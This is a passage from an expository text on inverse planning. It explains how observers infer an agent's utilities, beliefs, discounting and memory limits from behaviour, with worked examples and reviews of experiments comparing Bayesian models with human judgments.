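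In the example of the woman's town, a few restrictions make the model testable and let us estimate k and c − d from her choices. Suppose her utilities are c for the cafe, d for donuts and −k for each step, she chooses by softmax with α = 1, and she plans as if she will always choose the best action later. As long as the cafe is the better choice, the utility of going east exceeds that of going west by c − d − 2k at the office and by 2k at each of the next two corners. The model therefore predicts that she turns back equally often at both corners, which could easily be false. If she turns back 12% of the time at each, k is 1. If she also sets off east 98% of the time, c − d is about 6.

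These numbers also make the earlier forecast for the office move more precise. The move leaves her one block from a donut shop and eight from the cafe, so the gap becomes c − d − 7k = −1. With nothing left for the modeller to adjust, the forecast is that she should set off for donuts about 73% of the time. Rawat and Rust give forecasting the effects of changes with no close precedent as a main reason for estimating preferences instead of just summarising behaviour.

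If she goes for donuts about 73% of the time, the test supports the combination of utilities and planner. An agent with the opposite utilities, who hates the cafe but reliably acts against her own wishes, would make the same choices equally often after the move. We reject that explanation because we assume that people generally try to get what they want. An observer who wants to buy her a lunch she likes needs that assumption as much as the data.

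## Simulated agents with false beliefs and biases

*Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs* describes Fred, a smoker whose behaviour is hard to square with the assumption that people generally try to get what they want. Fred smokes every day, although he has tried to quit several times, still wants to, and knows both the health risks and how strong the cravings get. If quitting has the higher expected utility for him, a softmax model gives smoking a probability below one half each day, however much noise it assumes in his choices. Thirty days of smoking in a row would then have a probability of less than one in a billion. Anyone who fits a softmax model to his behaviour will therefore infer that he prefers to smoke.

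That model would accurately predict that Fred will smoke tomorrow. It would not easily explain why he buys nicotine patches and throws away full packets, and an adviser who relied on it might recommend a cheaper brand of cigarettes instead of helping him quit. Softmax noise can account for random mistakes, but Fred acts against his own wishes systematically, and he may act on them reliably in everything else.

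False beliefs don't easily explain Fred's smoking either. In a POMDP, only an observation can change a belief. A craving changes what Fred wants but gives him no information about the world, so it can't make him believe, even for a few minutes, that smoking is good for him. Researchers can instead write the systematic error into the agent's program and test the program on simulated agents, whose true utilities they know.

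### Discounting that reverses preferences

An ordinary discounter multiplies a reward that is d days away by γ^d. A hyperbolic discounter multiplies it by 1/(1 + kd), where a larger k means more impatience. Suppose k = 1 and someone can have 100 dollars now or 110 tomorrow. The 110 is worth only 110/2 = 55 to her now, so she takes the 100. If both payments are 30 days further off, the 100 is worth 100/31, or about 3.23, and the 110 is worth 110/32, or about 3.44, so she would rather wait for the larger sum. The two are equally attractive when the smaller payment is nine days away, and she prefers the 100 when it is closer than that.

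Any k above 0.1 produces a reversal with these sums. Exponential discounting never does, because the second payment is always worth 1.1γ times the first. With γ = 0.95, the payments are worth about 21.5 and 22.4 a month before the first is due, and 100 and 104.5 on the day it is due. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites a 1955 proof by Strotz that only exponential discounting rules out such reversals.

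A preference reversal creates a problem for planning, as their gym example shows. A membership has a utility of −1, a workout −16, and the resulting benefit 30, each one step after the last. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 from home, more than the 0 for staying there. Once the agent has paid and is at the gym, the workout and its benefit are together worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home for 0 is better.

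Whether she buys the membership depends on whether she predicts that she will change her mind. A Naive agent assumes that her later self will weigh things as she does today, so she pays, then goes home and ends up with −1. A Sophisticated agent predicts the change and doesn't buy. Neither gets the 13 that the plan would yield without discounting. The distinction goes back to a 1999 paper by O'Donoghue and Rabin. Duke University's *Naive QH Discounting* (2024) describes their Naive person as someone who gives extra weight to the present but falsely believes that she will discount exponentially from now on.

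In a program, the two agents differ by one line. The function that computes expected utility needs a new argument, `delay`, which counts how far ahead the agent is looking. (The count of steps left is omitted here.)

```
expectedUtility(state, action, delay):
    average over runs of:
        u = utility(state, action) / (1 + k × delay)
        next = draw from transition(state, action)
        if next ends the walk:
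            return u
        nextAction = draw from agent(next, delay + 1)   # Naive
        return u + expectedUtility(next, nextAction, delay + 1)
```

For a Sophisticated agent, the modeller replaces `agent(next, delay + 1)` with `agent(next, 0)`. Every agent has a delay of 0 when it actually acts, so only the Sophisticated agent predicts its own choices correctly.

### Two walks past a donut shop

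*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) puts these agents on a street grid like Bob's, with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two identical branches of a donut chain, D1 and D2. Alice starts along the shortest route to the cafe, which passes D2, but stops there to eat donuts. No efficient plan explains this walk, because she should have kept walking if she wanted the cafe, and D1 was closer to her starting point if she wanted donuts. Beth reaches the cafe by a longer route that avoids D2.

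Each restaurant has one utility on arrival and another a step later, so that a meal can be tempting and then regretted. Suppose donuts give 10 on arrival and −10 afterwards, while the cafe gives −10 and then 20. If k = 1 and walking is free, the distances on the grid in the online book lead to these discounted values:

| Destination | Value from the start | Value from the corner beside D2 |
|---|---|---|
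| D1 | 0.33 | not nearby |
| D2 | 0.24 | 1.67 |
| Cafe by the short route | 0.97 | 1.50 |
| Cafe by the long route | 0.82 | not on this route |

At the start, the best option is the short route to the cafe. Alice, who is Naive, predicts her choice at the corner using the values in the first column, so she expects to walk on. When she gets there, the second column applies and she goes in for donuts. Beth has the same utilities but is Sophisticated. She predicts her choice at the corner using the second column, so she rules out the short route and takes the long one, because 0.82 is better than 0.33.

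Evans and colleagues use Bayes' rule as before, with a uniform prior, to infer an agent's characteristics from its choices. They now infer k and the agent's type (time-consistent, Naive or Sophisticated) as well as its utilities, beliefs and α. The joint posterior shows how a conclusion about one of these quantities depends on the others.

If Alice knows the town, her walk implies that she is either very noisy or Naive. If she is Naive, the cafe must be better than donuts, but not by much. In the example above, the cafe's later utility must be between about 14.3 and 20.8. A noiseless Alice would go straight to D1 if it were lower and would resist D2 if it were higher.

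Beth's walk becomes more ambiguous if the noodle shop is closed and she may not know it. Her long route goes past it, so she may have wanted noodles, found the shop shut and settled for the cafe. If she was confident it was open, her walk suggests that she likes noodles a lot. If she knew it was closed, the walk is no evidence about whether she likes noodles.

In the last example, the same agent eats donuts in two episodes and takes Beth's long route to the cafe in the third. The model assigns a probability of 0.59 (±0.05) to the agent preferring the cafe. A donut lover has no reason to make that detour, but a cafe lover with a weakness for donuts could take all three walks. This probability rose further when the prior made high noise less likely. A model without time inconsistency infers a preference for donuts and treats the detour as noise, which also makes its predictions of later choices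 vague. Counting meals can therefore mislead, but at odds of only about 1.4 to 1, the agent's preference remains very uncertain.

### Asking people to explain the walks

Evans and colleagues tested whether people draw similar conclusions from the same walks. In their first experiment, 120 people saw Alice's walk or Beth's, after two earlier episodes that suggested the agent liked the cafe best. Participants knew that the agent had accurate knowledge of the town. They scored four explanations from 1 to 3, and the highest-scoring explanation was that Alice gave in to temptation and that Beth avoided it. The other explanations included a wish for variety and a liking for donuts or for long walks. This was a fairly easy test for the temptation account, because the earlier episodes had already provided evidence against a simple liking for donuts.

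In the second experiment, 31 people explained Alice's walk and 40 explained Beth's, this time without seeing earlier episodes or being told what the agent knew. They wrote their own explanations, which the researchers matched to properties of the model. People suggested that Alice didn't know D1 was open, or that she liked D2 better, and that Beth had expected to find the noodle shop open. Explanations like these scored higher than temptation, both among participants and in the model. Temptation scores lower in the model because it produces these walks only for a narrow range of utilities. For each walk, the property that scored lowest of the four was the same among participants as in the model.

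In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three episodes with two donut meals, and 54% of them inferred that the agent preferred the cafe. Evans and colleagues compare this share of participants with the 59% probability that the model assigned to the same preference, but the two measures aren't equivalent. If every participant had been 59% sure and had named the more likely preference, all 50 would have chosen the cafe. The result is also compatible with an even split, whether the 95% margin is the 7 points given in the paper or the 14 or so that the usual formula gives if each person gave a single answer.

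Together, the experiments suggest that people readily explain odd behaviour by temptation or ignorance instead of random error, and don't simply assume that someone likes best whatever they choose most often. The experiments don't test whether real people choose paths the way Alice does. The judges were explaining drawings of a path, and their intuitions about temptation could be widely shared but wrong. Evans and colleagues list more realistic settings and a better standard than human judgment as priorities for later work.

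### Ten days to a deadline

The online book gives an example where assuming the wrong planner leads to a bad forecast as well as a wrong utility. An agent has ten days to finish a task. Doing the work has a utility of −1 and brings a reward R the next day, reduced by 0.1 for each day of delay. In the book's code, the agent waits eight times, works at the ninth and last opportunity, and collects the reward on the tenth day.

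A Naive discounter can behave like this even if she cares about the task. With k = 2 and R = 4, working now is worth −1 + 4/3 = 0.33 on the first day, and working tomorrow is worth −1/3 + 3.9/5 = 0.45, so she puts it off. Working tomorrow also looks better on each of the next seven days. At the last opportunity, working is worth −1 + 3.2/3 = 0.07 and never doing the task is worth 0, so she works.

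Two observers watch her and update their estimates daily. Both start with R equally likely to be 0.5, 2, 3 and so on up to 8, and with α anywhere from 0.1 to 1,000. The first assumes she is time-consistent. The second also allows for her being a Naive agent with k equal to 0.5, 1, 2 or 4.

To the first observer, a delay makes little sense if R is 2 or more, because waiting only reduces the reward. So each day of waiting is evidence either that she is noisy or that the task isn't worth doing. By a hand calculation from the book's priors, the probability that R is only 0.5 rises from 12.5% at the start to 39% after one day's wait, 59% after two, 76% after three, 87% after four and above 99% after eight. The book reports that this observer then gives a probability of 0.005 to her doing the work at the last minute. When she does it, nearly all the probability moves to values of α of 1 or less,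 because only an extremely noisy agent would pass up a good option eight times and then take it.

The second observer gives last-minute work a probability of only about 0.2, mainly because many kinds of agent wait and most of them never work. At α = 1,000, for instance, agents with 16 of the 40 combinations of R and k wait on all eight occasions, and only four of those 16 then do the task. When she does the work, those four combinations remain, with rewards of 4, 6, 7 and 8. The observer therefore concludes that she cared about the task and discounts heavily, and barely changes the estimate of her noise.

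If the person then does the work, a forecast of 0.2 is much better than one of 0.005, and it fits what most people know about deadlines. But the example includes a Naive procrastinator by design. A time-consistent person could also have reasons to wait that neither observer considered, such as expecting a quieter week or thinking that the task could be cancelled.

### Looking only a few steps ahead

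People may also neglect the future because working it out takes too much effort. The online book distinguishes bounds, which are limits on memory or computing time that would make any agent fail on a large enough problem, from biases, which are errors on problems that are trivial for a computer.

The simplest bound is a limit on how far ahead an agent plans. The book's Reward-myopic agent makes a new plan at each step, as if time would run out after a fixed number of steps. If the hungry woman looks only two steps ahead, walking east from her office appears to bring only negative utility, because the cafe is three blocks away, so she turns west for donuts. If a friend first walks her one block east, the cafe is only two blocks away and she goes there. Skalse and Abate treat this limit as a discount function that is 1 up to some delay and 0 beyond it. Because this function isn't exponential,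 it can reverse preferences, as hyperbolic discounting does.

A limited lookahead also discourages exploration. In another of the book's examples, an agent repeatedly chooses between chocolate and an unfamiliar option. The unfamiliar option either always yields champagne, with a utility of 20, or always yields nothing, and the agent gives champagne a probability of 0.3. If the agent has ten choices and plans for all of them, it should try the unfamiliar option once unless chocolate has a utility above about 16.2. An agent that considers only the next choice will stick to chocolate if its utility is above 6. So an observer who assumes full planning and sees the agent choose chocolate will infer a strong preference for it, and the longer the series of choices, the stronger the inferred preference. An observer who allows for short lookahead will infer a weaker preference, because the agent may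 have ignored the later benefits of exploring.

The book's Update-myopic agent counts all future rewards but assumes that it will stop learning after a few steps. Suppose it knows a nearby restaurant of quality 3 and two restaurants further away, one of quality 5 and one of quality 0, but doesn't know which is which. It could find out by walking up to them and seeing which was busy. If it expects to have stopped learning by then, it values each at the average, 2.5, and chooses the nearby restaurant.

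### Drivers who overlook things and walkers who forget

More recent studies examine whether an observer can measure such limits from behaviour. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) simulated drivers who plan as if only some of the objects on the road existed. Their model extends value-guided construal, a theory of how people simplify a problem before planning. At the start of a trip, the driver picks a set of objects to attend to. The probability of picking a set rises with the utility the resulting plan would actually yield and falls with the number of objects in the set. Each driver's biases, such as one towards or against noticing ice, shift these probabilities.

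In a small grid world, simulated drivers gained 100 points for reaching their goal, lost 10 for hitting a traffic cone and lost 100 for hitting a parked car. On ice they slipped sideways with probability 0.4. Banerjee and colleagues created 1,000 drivers with random biases about ice, cones and parked cars, recorded 125 trips by each, and estimated the biases from the trips. They recovered the biases about ice and cones well, but those about parked cars less well. The penalty for hitting a parked car is so large that most drivers attend to parked cars whatever their bias, so the bias rarely affects what they do.

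They also tried to explain a driver who tends to overlook ice by supposing that the driver likes it. In a hand-picked scenario, they kept the true rewards and fitted a bonus for driving on ice, along with noise and a discount factor. The fitted driver was more erratic than the original and sometimes failed to reach the goal. The original had visited two ice patches about equally often, but the fitted driver mostly avoided the second. Fitting a separate reward for every move in every square could have matched the original more closely, but would not have helped on a different road. Modelling an inattentive driver as one who likes ice can therefore reproduce the driver's behaviour poorly, though a single chosen scenario can't show how often this happens.

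For a more realistic test, the researchers took ten traffic scenes from Waymo's recordings of real roads. They simulated 215 drivers, each attending to one other vehicle at a time, with three biases based on how that vehicle was moving. Eighty trips of nine seconds each, or 12 minutes of driving per driver, were enough to recover the biases reliably, and less data gave larger errors. The surrounding cars followed their recorded paths, but the drivers whose biases the method recovered were all simulated. The method was also given their rewards and the list of possible biases in advance.

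Memory was the limit that interested Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*. Their agent walks through a T-shaped maze, where an object in a side room shows which arm of the T contains the reward. At every step, each memory of having seen the object disappears with probability θ. The usual belief update no longer works for such an agent, because losing an old memory changes its belief after the fact. The agent has to recompute its belief from whatever it still remembers. It does choose its actions in light of its forgetfulness, so its mistakes have a pattern:

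| θ | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Looks once and goes straight to the right arm |
| 0.4 | Looks at the object several times before leaving |
| 0.7 | Leaves, forgets, and goes back to check |
| 1 | Skips the room and guesses |

At θ = 0.4, the agent remembers a single sighting for three steps only 22% of the time, so it looks repeatedly. An observer who thought the agent had a perfect memory might conclude that it enjoyed looking at the object.

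Zhu and colleagues drew θ from eleven values between 0 and 1 and estimated it as the agent moved. The average error had fallen by 90% by step 45 and was 0.0087 after 100 steps. In one run with a true θ of 0.4, the estimate stayed between 0.4 and 0.6 for a while, because those two values produce similar behaviour. They then trained a simulated assistant to help these agents, with a small penalty for each hint. It mostly left agents with good memories alone and gave moderately forgetful ones a mixture of reminders and directions. It gave mainly directions to those with θ of 0.9 or more, since they would forget a reminder at once.

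### What recovery in a simulation shows

These studies show how much data an observer needs and which quantities can be told apart, questions that theory alone leaves open. They also reveal limits that would apply to real people. If 125 trips aren't enough to identify a simulated driver's bias about parked cars when everything else in the model is correct, 125 similar trips by a real driver won't be enough either.

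However, the observer's candidates in these simulations include the true kind of agent. Zhu and colleagues generated behaviour with eleven memory settings and then searched among the same eleven, and the observer knew how the maze worked and how memories decay. They acknowledge that their memory model is probably too simple for realistic agents. Banerjee and colleagues' simulated drivers choose what to attend to only once, whereas real drivers shift their attention when a child steps off the kerb. Given recordings of a real driver, the program would still return three bias estimates, but we couldn't tell from the simulations what those estimates mean.

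The risk of misreading an agent is greatest when different causes produce similar behaviour. In one economic model, an agent has no self-control problem, but its forecasts get noisier the further ahead it looks. It discounts distant rewards as if hyperbolically and reverses its preferences, but it has no wish to bind its future self. An observer that considers only time-consistent, Naive and Sophisticated agents would probably classify it as Naive and recommend help with temptation, when it needs better forecasts. To find out whether any of the models considered fits real people, researchers have to compare the models' predictions with new choices by real people.

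### When more biases mean less certainty

One could object that every bias on the list gives the observer another way to explain the same behaviour. Temptation, noodles or noise could already explain Beth's detour. If the observer also has to consider forgetfulness, short lookahead and inattention, Beth's tastes may become impossible to determine. If the list of planners is unrestricted, Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies, and any utilities fit any behaviour.

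Skalse and Abate show that the problem is serious even when the observer knows which kind of discounter the agent is. For softmax agents that discount exponentially, the remaining ambiguity is harmless in a fixed environment, but with other forms of discounting it can leave the observer unable to tell which policy is best. In the gym example, a Sophisticated agent with k = 1, α = 1 and the utilities above (−1 for the membership, −16 for the workout and 30 for the benefit) buys a membership about 39% of the time and, once it has bought one, works out about 27% of the time. An agent with utilities of about −0.33, −1 and 0 behaves identically. Only the first agent has anything to gain from exercise, so an assistant should encourage only that one, but no amount of watching them in this gym would distinguish them.

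According to a note in the source file of one chapter of the online book, this lack of identifiability doesn't undermine the book's approach. Sometimes the best an observer can do is rule out the preferences that don't fit and stay uncertain about the rest. The ambiguity remains even if the observer leaves a bias off the list. The observer has then given zero probability to an explanation that may be true, as the first observer did with the procrastinator, and becomes confident of something false. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (2018) considers agents with two competing decision systems, and shows that an observer who assumes a single rational actor can infer the wrong goals and recommend interventions that leave the agent worse off. An adapted algorithm that allowed for both systems inferred the goals correctly.

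The reply seems right within limits. A longer list also has a built-in penalty, because an explanation that needs finely tuned utilities gets less probability, as temptation did in the second experiment with human judges. But the uncertainty is justified only if the prior is reasonable and the list includes the true explanation.

An uncertain observer can at least look for more informative behaviour. In *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026) simulated planners who pay to uncover rewards on a branching tree before choosing a path. The planners look one, two or three steps ahead and remember only the last few rewards they uncovered. A tree two levels deep can't separate a lookahead of two from one of three, because there is no third step to consider. The researchers therefore scored each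 tree by how much it was expected to reduce uncertainty about the planner. No single tree was best for every purpose, so measuring lookahead alone may need a different task from measuring both lookahead and memory. In the gym example, an observer could offer the workout without the membership, or bring the benefit forward by a day. If the benefit arrived with the workout, the first agent would gain 14 by exercising and the second would still lose 1.

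## Experiments on how people explain others' actions

People could interpret one another as softmax planners even if nobody is one. An observer who sees a stranger hurry east and concludes that she wants something there is using a theory about the stranger, which may be false. Researchers have mostly studied whether people use such a theory by showing them scripted figures on a screen, as in the donut-shop experiments, and asking what the figures want.

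### Aliens in a maze

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, showed 16 people animations of a dot crossing a 17-by-9 grid. The dot represented an intelligent alien heading for one of three goals, A, B or C, and a wall stood in its way. Each animation stopped partway, and participants rated how likely each goal was. The 99 animations differed in the position of goal C, the wall, the path and the stopping point.

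Some of the walls had a gap. In one pair of animations, the alien takes the same path around the end of the wall, and that path could lead to A or B. When the wall is solid, people rate the two goals about equally likely. When it has a gap, they rate B much less likely, because an alien heading for B could have taken a shorter route through it. People must therefore be taking into account a route that the alien didn't use.

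Inverse planning predicts this effect. In the model, each step lowers the alien's utility by 1, or by √2 on a diagonal, and the alien chooses its steps by softmax. The observer infers the alien's goal by applying Bayes' rule to the steps so far. Baker and colleagues compared three versions of the model. In the first, the alien has one fixed goal. In the second, it may change its goal after any step. In the third, it may want to visit some other square on the way. They also tested a simple rule by which the goal is probably whatever the alien has just moved towards.

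In a second experiment, another 16 people saw a longer path and judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. In a third, 23 people saw between one and four complete paths by the same alien and predicted which of two routes it would take from a new starting place. The table gives the cross-validated correlations between each model and the average ratings:

| Model | Current goal | Earlier goal | Next route |
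|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Goal with a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The plain softmax planner with fixed utilities (first row) has the lowest correlation in every column. The good fits therefore depend heavily on which goals the observer considers, and the best set of goals differs between experiments. If researchers could always choose the set after seeing people's ratings, the theory would be hard to refute. Baker and colleagues reply that the choice need not depend on the ratings. In each experiment, the model that gave the aliens' paths the highest probability also matched people's ratings best, so an ideal observer would have chosen the same model from the paths alone. This is a good answer, although they offered it to resolve a puzzle in results they already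 had.

In the first experiment, the last-move rule does almost as well as the best model because the two agree on most animations. They disagree when the alien has gone round a wall with a gap and its latest steps fit goals A and B equally well. People then rate A nearly twice as likely as B, while the rule gives them about the same probability. The evidence against the rule therefore comes from a small group of animations designed to separate the models, and the overall correlation provides little. The third experiment separates the models more clearly. People inferred a stop on the way when the alien made a large detour through the same square from different starting points, but not when a wall explained the bend in its path. The last-move rule can't represent such a stop, so Baker and colleagues had to extend it before it could make predictions for this experiment.

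The researchers also fitted the noise parameter α separately in each experiment, and the best values were 2, 0.5 and 5. At these values, an action that is one step better than another is about 7 times as likely in the first experiment, 1.6 times in the second and 148 times in the third. Baker and colleagues suggest that the instructions in the second experiment made the aliens sound unpredictable, that judging in hindsight was harder, and that the paths in the third were less erratic. These explanations are plausible, but they came after the fitting. A low α could also mean either that people thought the aliens were erratic or that people were unsure of their own answers. Still, a wide range of values gave correlations close to the best ones, so the fits don't depend on choosing α precisely.

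### Lunch from a food truck

The aliens could see the whole maze, so observers did not need to consider false beliefs. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) introduced false beliefs with the example of a student who leaves his office for lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks visit the campus, but it has only two parking spots, and a building hides one of them. The student can see the Korean truck in the near spot. He walks past it, looks round the building, finds the Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one. People conclude that he likes Mexican food best and had thought the Mexican truck was in the hidden spot, even though the animation never shows that truck.

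The observer can't tell from the walk alone whether the student was fairly confident of finding the Mexican truck or very keen on Mexican food, and has to infer both together. Suppose that walking round the building lowers the student's utility by 3, and coming back lowers it by another 3. If he thinks there is a 60% chance of finding the Mexican truck, and would otherwise return for Korean food, the walk is worthwhile if he values Mexican food at least 7 more than Korean. If he thinks the chance is only 30%, the difference must be at least 17. His return is more informative about Lebanese food. He was standing next to the Lebanese truck and still walked back, so he must value Korean food at least 3 more than Lebanese.

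In the first experiment, 16 people rated the student's desires and initial beliefs in 73 scenarios. The researchers modelled him as a POMDP planner who sees whatever is in his line of sight and chooses actions by softmax. They compared this model with one in which he always knows where the trucks are, one in which he doesn't mind how far he walks, and a motion-cue rule that used ten fitted weights to turn his movement towards or away from each spot directly into ratings.

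A second experiment, with 176 people online, reversed the problem. Participants knew that the agent preferred food cart A to B and B to C, and that A and B might be closed, but they couldn't see which cart was where. On one path, the agent looks at the north spot, checks the west one and returns to eat in the north. He wouldn't have left an open A, or come back without checking the east if A might still be there, so A must be in the west and closed. If the north cart were C, he would also have checked the east for B, so the north cart must be B. Most participants and the model reached this answer.

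| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Cart locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Agent knows where everything is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking is free | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Motion cues | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The motion cues predict belief ratings as well as the full model does. Baker and colleagues reply that the cues' predictions fall into two clusters, with little variation inside each, and that the same cues do badly on desires. That favours a single account of beliefs and desires, but the belief ratings alone don't show that people reason about minds. The cart experiment is stronger evidence because the researchers had not developed the model for that question, yet it did much better than the cues, even though the cue rule had 48 newly fitted weights.

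The correlation of 0.91 for desires is also based on 73 scenarios of only seven types, such as going straight to the near truck or checking the far spot and returning. Among scenarios of the same type, the model's predictions had no detectable relation to people's desire ratings (a partial correlation of 0.07, with a 95% interval that includes zero). The model correctly predicted that desire ratings would vary less within a type than belief ratings, and its predictions for belief correlated weakly with people's ratings within a type, at 0.28.

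Baker and colleagues produced 78 scenarios but excluded five because they were inconsistent with a rational agent. Softmax gives even a foolish path some probability, so the model could have made predictions for these too. People's judgments of the excluded scenarios would be useful, because paths that make no sense directly test whether observers insist on a rational explanation.

### What a correlation with averages can establish

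All of these correlations compare a model with ratings averaged over participants. Suppose the model gives goal A a probability of 75%. If 12 of 16 people are certain of A and the other 4 are certain of B, the average rating for A is 75%, the same as if everyone were 75% sure. The average ratings can therefore match a Bayesian model even when no individual's ratings do.

A correlation also ignores scale, so predictions that all lie between 45% and 55% can correlate perfectly with ratings that range from 10% to 90%. Nor does it show how people reach their answers. In 2017, Baker and colleagues presented their theory as a claim about what people compute, and suggested that observers might alternate between guessing beliefs and guessing desires instead of considering every combination of the two.

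The experiments show that people's average judgments depend on the cost of walking, the available routes and what the agent can see, in roughly the proportions that inverse planning predicts. Removing either costs or false beliefs from the model makes the fit clearly worse.

### Observers who expect plans to fail

An optimal planner with softmax noise makes each mistake independently. But in real plans, one oversight can lead to many wasted steps, as when someone walks all the way to a locked door before noticing that she needs a second key. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues modelled such failures in *Online Bayesian goal inference for boundedly rational planning agents* (2020). Their agent searches for a plan with limited computation, follows the partial plan it finds, and searches again when that plan runs out. The observer uses a method called Sequential Inverse Plan Search to infer the agent's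 goal and partial plans together.

The method is a form of sequential Monte Carlo in which each partial run, or particle, is a guess about the goal and the plan so far. When the agent acts, the program multiplies each particle's weight by the probability of that action under that particle. The program runs a new search for a particle only when that particle's plan has run out, so it doesn't have to solve the whole planning problem for every possible goal after every step.

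Suppose a player takes five steps towards a door that she can't yet get through. An observer who assumes optimal planning treats each step as a separate mistake. If someone who wants the gem behind the door would take each step with probability 0.1, the probability of all five is 1 in 100,000. If someone who wants a different gem would take each step with probability 0.3, the probability of all five is about 1 in 400. The observer concludes, at odds of 243 to 1, that she wants the other gem. Now suppose the observer allows a 10% chance that her planning stopped before the second lock, in which case she would walk confidently to the door. If she wants the gem behind the door, the probability of all five steps is now about 0.1, and the odds become about 41 to 1 in favour of that gem. The observer can explain all five steps by one oversight, and also learns that she needs help.

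Later comparisons with human judgments have used the algorithm without testing this idea. The 2026 study of watching and exploring, described below, assumes a near-optimal planner and assigns one particle to every combination of goal and belief. Its results support inverse planning in general but don't show whether people expect others' plans to be short-sighted.

### The same path under different rules

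Researchers wrote the models for the maze and truck experiments by hand. In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) instead had a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, write the model from the instructions that participants read. Gemini writes the rules of the environment in a planning language, lists the possible goals, beliefs and costs, and translates the pictures into states square by square. An extended version of Sequential Inverse Plan Search then does the inference.

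They applied this system to the food trucks and to an earlier task about an astronaut, in which people judge how hard different kinds of ground are to cross and how valuable some packages are. They also recruited 100 people for five versions of a game in which a player collects coloured keys to reach one of four gems. The table compares the system with OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model that received the same pictures and text:

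| Task | Synthesised model | o3 | One half of participants against the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks: beliefs | 0.80 | 0.52 | – |
| Trucks: desires | 0.75 | 0.45 | – |
| Astronaut: rewards | 0.87 | 0.33 | – |
| Astronaut: costs | 0.75 | 0.80 | – |
| One key per door | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Two keys per door | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Reusable keys | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Keys open doors of another colour | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
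| Two players cooperating | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.73 |

The synthesised model is ahead in six rows and o3 in three. Newer AI systems have since overtaken o3, so the table is a poor guide to what language models can do now. But the inference step clearly mattered. When the researchers gave Gemini the rules and agent model it had written and asked it to judge the goals directly, its judgements never correlated with people's above 0.57. A model can score above the figures in the last column, because averages over all participants are more stable than averages over half of them.

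The most informative comparison of how people reason uses one animation with two sets of rules. The player walks up a few steps and turns right. If each key opens only one door, people think she wants gem B, because for any other gem she would have collected the closer keys on the left. If keys are reusable, one key on the right is enough to reach gem A as well, and people rate A and B almost equally. The synthesised model's ratings shift in the same way. A rule based only on motion would give the same answer both times, because the motion is identical.

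Ying and colleagues chose tasks that hand-built models already explained well, and they had to spell out the available actions, whereas people usually work out for themselves that, for example, nobody can walk through a building. The study therefore shows that a program can assemble the right model when the instructions state everything relevant, which is easier than understanding a stranger in everyday life.

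### Watching others or exploring alone

People sometimes have to decide whether watching someone is worth the effort. *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) studies this decision with a game in which a player needs an amulet to get past a barrier to a treasure chest. Several wizards look alike, but only one has the amulet. The player can explore, spending 3 points a step and 5 for each wizard she tries, or spend 1 point to watch another character take a step. An expert character knows which wizard has the amulet, but may be heading for a chest that doesn't require one. Unspent points count towards a bonus.

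Whether the player should watch the expert or explore depends on what she thinks the expert wants. Suppose she would lose 40 points by trying every wizard and then walking to the chest, but 29 by going straight to the right wizard and then to the chest. If six steps of watching are certain to reveal the right wizard, she would lose 6 + 29 = 35 points by watching, so she should watch. If there is an even chance that the expert is heading elsewhere and will reveal nothing, her expected loss from watching is 0.5 × 35 + 0.5 × (6 + 40) = 40.5 points, so she should explore.

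The model makes this comparison at every step and infers the expert's goal by inverse planning. The softmax rule describes only the character the player watches. In the model, the player always takes the option with the lower expected cost. Ying and colleagues fixed α at 0.5 in advance for all four experiments. This produces less noise than α = 0.5 in the alien maze, because a step here costs 3 points instead of 1. An action worse by one step is about 4.5 times less likely than the better one, compared with 1.6 times in the maze.

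The analysis covered 298 people, who each played ten rounds. The first experiment had one expert and one chest, the second added two more chests, and the third added another expert. The fourth replaced one expert with a novice who had to try wizards one by one. The correlation between the predicted and actual number of steps spent watching was between 0.90 and 0.95 in every experiment. Across all the experiments, the model scored 0.89 on a measure of agreement that, unlike correlation, penalises predictions that are consistently too high or too low. Versions without the cost comparison, inference about goals, or both scored at most 0.21.

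Whether people watched the expert or the novice depended on the map. They watched the novice on a map with few wizards, where the novice stood next to one and their next move would quickly show whether that wizard had the amulet, but watched the expert on a map with many wizards, where ruling out one would help little. A rule such as "copy whoever knows most" doesn't explain this reversal.

This study avoids one of the main objections to the earlier ones because the researchers didn't fit the parameters to people's choices. But it compares the full model with weaker alternatives, all three of which are the same model with parts removed or replaced by fixed rules. All four versions predicted the total points spent well, so the evidence for the full model comes from how much people watched. People watched more than it predicted, perhaps out of curiosity or caution. The model overestimates how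 many points exploring will take, because it assumes that the player will try every remaining wizard, although she would often find the amulet sooner. This should make it predict too much watching, yet people watched even more.

Here, unlike in the rating experiments, the data are participants' own choices. They suggest that people playing a small game with explicit prices weigh the cost of information against its likely use, but the data don't test whether people's choices follow softmax.

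### Letting AI agents write the models

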